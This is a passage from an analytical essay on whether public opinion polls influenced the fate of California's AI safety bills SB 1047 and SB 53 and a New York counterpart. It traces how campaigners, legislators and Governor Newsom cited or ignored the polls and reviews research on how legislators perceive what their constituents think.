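Most people who cited polls as evidence of what voters wanted were campaigners writing to officials. In September 2024, Economic Security Project Action aimed its release of the YouGov poll at Newsom. In New York, people who signed the Care2 petition sent Hochul a ready-made letter saying that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported "the bill's goals". The figure came directly after the claim that both houses had passed the bill with overwhelming bipartisan support.

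Wiener's release on the Assembly vote came close to using a poll in the same way. It quoted Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, who said, without giving a figure, that "the vast majority of Californians support this bill" and that it was great to see lawmakers agree. AIPI's two-sided polls had found smaller majorities for the bill than that phrase suggests.

Gounardes and Bores also described public opinion without citing a poll. "People want AI to make their lives better, not put it at risk," they wrote in their August statement, more than two months after Shelter published the 84 percent figure. They may have thought the number unnecessary because the bill had already passed, or weak because nobody had published the poll question.

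For a few provisions of SB 1047, voters' answers to a pollster can be compared with what the bill's author, Wiener, did next. In early August 2024, the AI Policy Institute presented its poll results as support for a strong bill and against Anthropic's changes. Later that month, Wiener's amendments moved the bill partway towards Anthropic's position and removed the Frontier Model Division. The American Prospect reported that the amendments met many of Anthropic's concerns and that the company then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

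Wiener didn't treat the poll as an instruction, with good reason. A month earlier, 34 percent of AIPI's respondents had no opinion on the division, and few of the others are likely to have heard of it before the survey. He learned more about how the rules would work in practice from a letter from a company that builds frontier models. The letter also improved the bill's chances of passing, since opponents could no longer claim that the whole industry was against it.

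The legislature records opinion in its own way, by listing the organisations that take a position. In the September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 56 names in support, five in opposition and four that would oppose the bill unless it was amended. The list gives the same weight to a federation of labour unions as to a single university laboratory. Encode appears to be listed three times, under slightly different names. One of the groups opposed unless amended was the Insights Association, which represents the market research industry.

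A coalition of organisations is a much worse measure of public opinion than even a badly worded poll, because nobody selected its members at random and anyone can organise one. But it shows legislators who is likely to campaign, give money or turn up at the next hearing, which a poll does not.

Hearings leave little time for polls either. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the June 18 session at which the committee considered SB 1047, records that the chair allowed two witnesses on each side of every bill, with two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. A witness with two minutes to explain a complicated bill would probably not use them to discuss polls. A witness or legislator in either state may still have quoted a poll at a hearing or on the floor.

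### Ammunition

The clearest uses of the polls were in the press. On the morning of the Assembly vote, Politico's newsletter carried poll figures from both camps, and Wiener answered the Chamber's poll by attacking its wording. He was right about much of the question, but his reply also served to discredit an awkward result. The Future of Life Institute had publicised AIPI's 59 percent figure in July, when the bill was still in the Assembly. Beacon's 84 percent figure appeared three days before New York's legislature voted.

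*New Statewide Poll Shows Two-Thirds Support for SB 50*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office in 2019, promoted a poll in which 66 percent of California voters backed his bill to allow apartment buildings near public transport and jobs. Wiener's reaction began, "Californians everywhere get it." Because he was comfortable quoting a favourable number then, it is mildly surprising that his release on the Assembly's passage of SB 1047 had none. The Chamber's poll may have made him reluctant to start another argument about surveys that day.

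The Chamber made a different argument to legislators than it had made to voters. In its 2024 poll, it told respondents that SB 1047 would make small startups pay large fines. In 2025, it joined two technology trade associations in a letter on SB 53 that the Assembly committee printed at length. They objected that the bill concentrated on large developers when "small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models", and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They called this view consistent with their position on SB 1047.

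The two arguments are compatible, since someone can believe both that size is a poor measure of risk and that startups need protection from fines. But a voter who heard only the poll question would not have guessed that the Chamber would soon fault a bill for leaving small companies out. The Chamber seems to have chosen its poll question for its effect on voters, and legislators could check the bill's thresholds themselves.

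The sponsors of SB 53 also left polls out of their case to the committee. In a letter that the committee reprinted, the Secure AI Project and its allies matched each of four working group recommendations to a part of the bill, but made no claim about public support. Both camps evidently thought that the expert report, which Newsom himself had commissioned, would carry more weight with him than another survey.

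### The order of events

SB 1047 passed both houses despite the 28 percent support in the Chamber's poll, and Newsom vetoed it despite the results of all the other polls. The dates make it doubtful that the legislature followed the polls, though the outcomes might suggest that it did and that the governor ignored them.

| Date in 2024 | Decision on SB 1047 | Polls since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
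| May 21 | Senate passes the bill | None |
| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee considers it | David Binder Research, 77% support |
| August 15 | Wiener announces amendments | AIPI, 59% and 65%; Chamber of Commerce, 28% |
| August 28 | Assembly passes the bill | AIPI, 70% (published that day) |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | Joint poll, 62%; YouGov, 80% nationally for signing; USC, 57% |

The Senate voted 32 to 1 while Binder's interviews were still under way. CalMatters lists the bill's floor time that day as four minutes. The only earlier survey connected with the legislation was AIPI's from October 2023, which covered the ideas in Wiener's outline. Strong support in the legislature therefore came before the later polls, which can at most have helped to preserve it.

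By late August, assemblymembers could choose between two polls with opposite results. Most of them were Democrats voting on a Democrat's bill, and KQED reported that the Appropriations Committee had approved it along party lines. They would probably have passed the bill even if nobody had conducted a poll.

Newsom's decision matched only the Chamber's result, the least reliable of the set. He probably did not believe that poll over all the others. An American Prospect article sympathetic to the bill described several pressures on him unrelated to polls. On August 15, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged him to veto the bill, and Pelosi announced her opposition the next day. Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended in breach of the state's Covid rules. The startup investor Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist with close ties to the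 governor.

The polls gave Newsom some reason to think a veto would do him little political harm. In AIPI's July survey, 34 percent were unsure whether he should sign, and 47 percent said a legislator's vote on the bill would not affect their own vote. Newsom also could not run for a third term as governor in 2026. If he was thinking about a presidential campaign, as Rozenshtein suggested he might be, the national YouGov poll was more relevant to him than it first appears. But he could reasonably have guessed that few voters in other states would remember the bill.

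Wiener's housing bills followed a similar pattern. SB 50 failed despite 66 percent support in a poll, according to *Senator Wiener’s Work on Transportation & Housing*, from his office. During the 2021 campaign to recall Newsom, *Yimby housing bills are wildly unpopular in the state*, from the San Francisco news site 48 Hills, reported a Binder poll of 600 voters that found heavy opposition to two housing bills Wiener had backed. The site called the result a warning to Newsom. The bills were probably SB 9 and SB 10, which Newsom signed two days after he won the recall election. In these cases a favourable poll was neither necessary nor sufficient for a bill to become law, but a handful of bills can't establish a rule, and the questions on housing may have been as loaded as those on AI.

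Officials may have considered the polls even though the official record doesn't mention them. Newsom's staff read the same newsletter as others in Sacramento politics, and campaigners sent their poll results directly to his office. California exempts correspondence with the governor from its public records law, so letters and memos that cited polls could exist without the public knowing. Politicians also dislike admitting that a poll decided a matter of principle. There seems to be no record of an official changing position on these bills soon after a poll appeared, or of a former aide describing how the office discussed one, either of which would be stronger evidence that the polls mattered.

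### What research on legislators suggests

Experiments show that legislators sometimes respond to polls. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special session of the state legislature in 2008. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Because they were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence that the information changed votes, although the study covered only one session of one legislature.

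The New Mexico survey had an advantage over the California polls because it measured opinion in each legislator's own district. It averaged about 150 respondents per district across the 70 state House districts, for a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The joint poll by AIPI and Ball had about 13 respondents for each of California's 80 Assembly districts. The margin for a group that small is about 27 points, so district results would not have been useful.

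Assemblymembers could still have inferred something about their own districts from a statewide poll. In early August, AIPI found majority support for the bill among Democrats, independents and Republicans. If each group answered much the same way across the state, every district would have had a majority for the bill. This reasoning depends on the question being fair to both sides, which a legislator would have had to judge.

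Legislators do not always know what their voters think. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) collected estimates of constituents' opinions from 3,765 state politicians in 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more than Democrats. Broockman and Skovron suggested that this was partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact politicians. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) later found the same conservative bias among most of 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

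Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found that senior congressional staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more distorted views of what constituents wanted. A California legislator who mostly heard about SB 1047 from the Chamber and the technology companies might likewise have underestimated support for it. A sound poll would have helped correct that mistake, and AIPI could cite this research to justify its work. However, none of these studies asked about AI, and the size of the votes for SB 1047 suggests that few legislators feared a backlash from voters.

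Offering legislators the correct figures may not help. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at an online summary of their constituents' opinions. Only 11 percent opened it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards. The New Mexico experiment, which this result seems to contradict, was a different kind of test. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators results on proposals they were about to vote on and then measured their votes, while Kalla and Porter offered figures on a range of national issues and measured what legislators believed. Poll results probably matter more when they concern a vote that is days away, as the August polls on SB 1047 did.

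The SB 1047 polls, however, came from interested parties and contradicted one another, whereas nobody in New Mexico was circulating a rival survey with the opposite result. A legislator who saw 28 and 70 percent side by side could easily justify dismissing both figures or believing the one they preferred. Butler and Adam Dynes (2016) found a similar reaction to the second in survey experiments with state and local politicians, who discounted the opinions of constituents who disagreed with them and justified this by assuming that those constituents knew less about the issue. Constituents who disagreed with a legislator about frontier models would often have known little about the subject, but so would those who agreed.

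*Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), by Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, argues that politicians mostly use opinion research to choose their words, after settling on a policy for other reasons. Its evidence comes from the fight over Bill Clinton's health plan and from the Republican Congress that followed. Newsom's veto message, written a year before he signed SB 53, would fit that account, with its assurances about safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". But he could have written the same message without seeing a poll, because he believed it.
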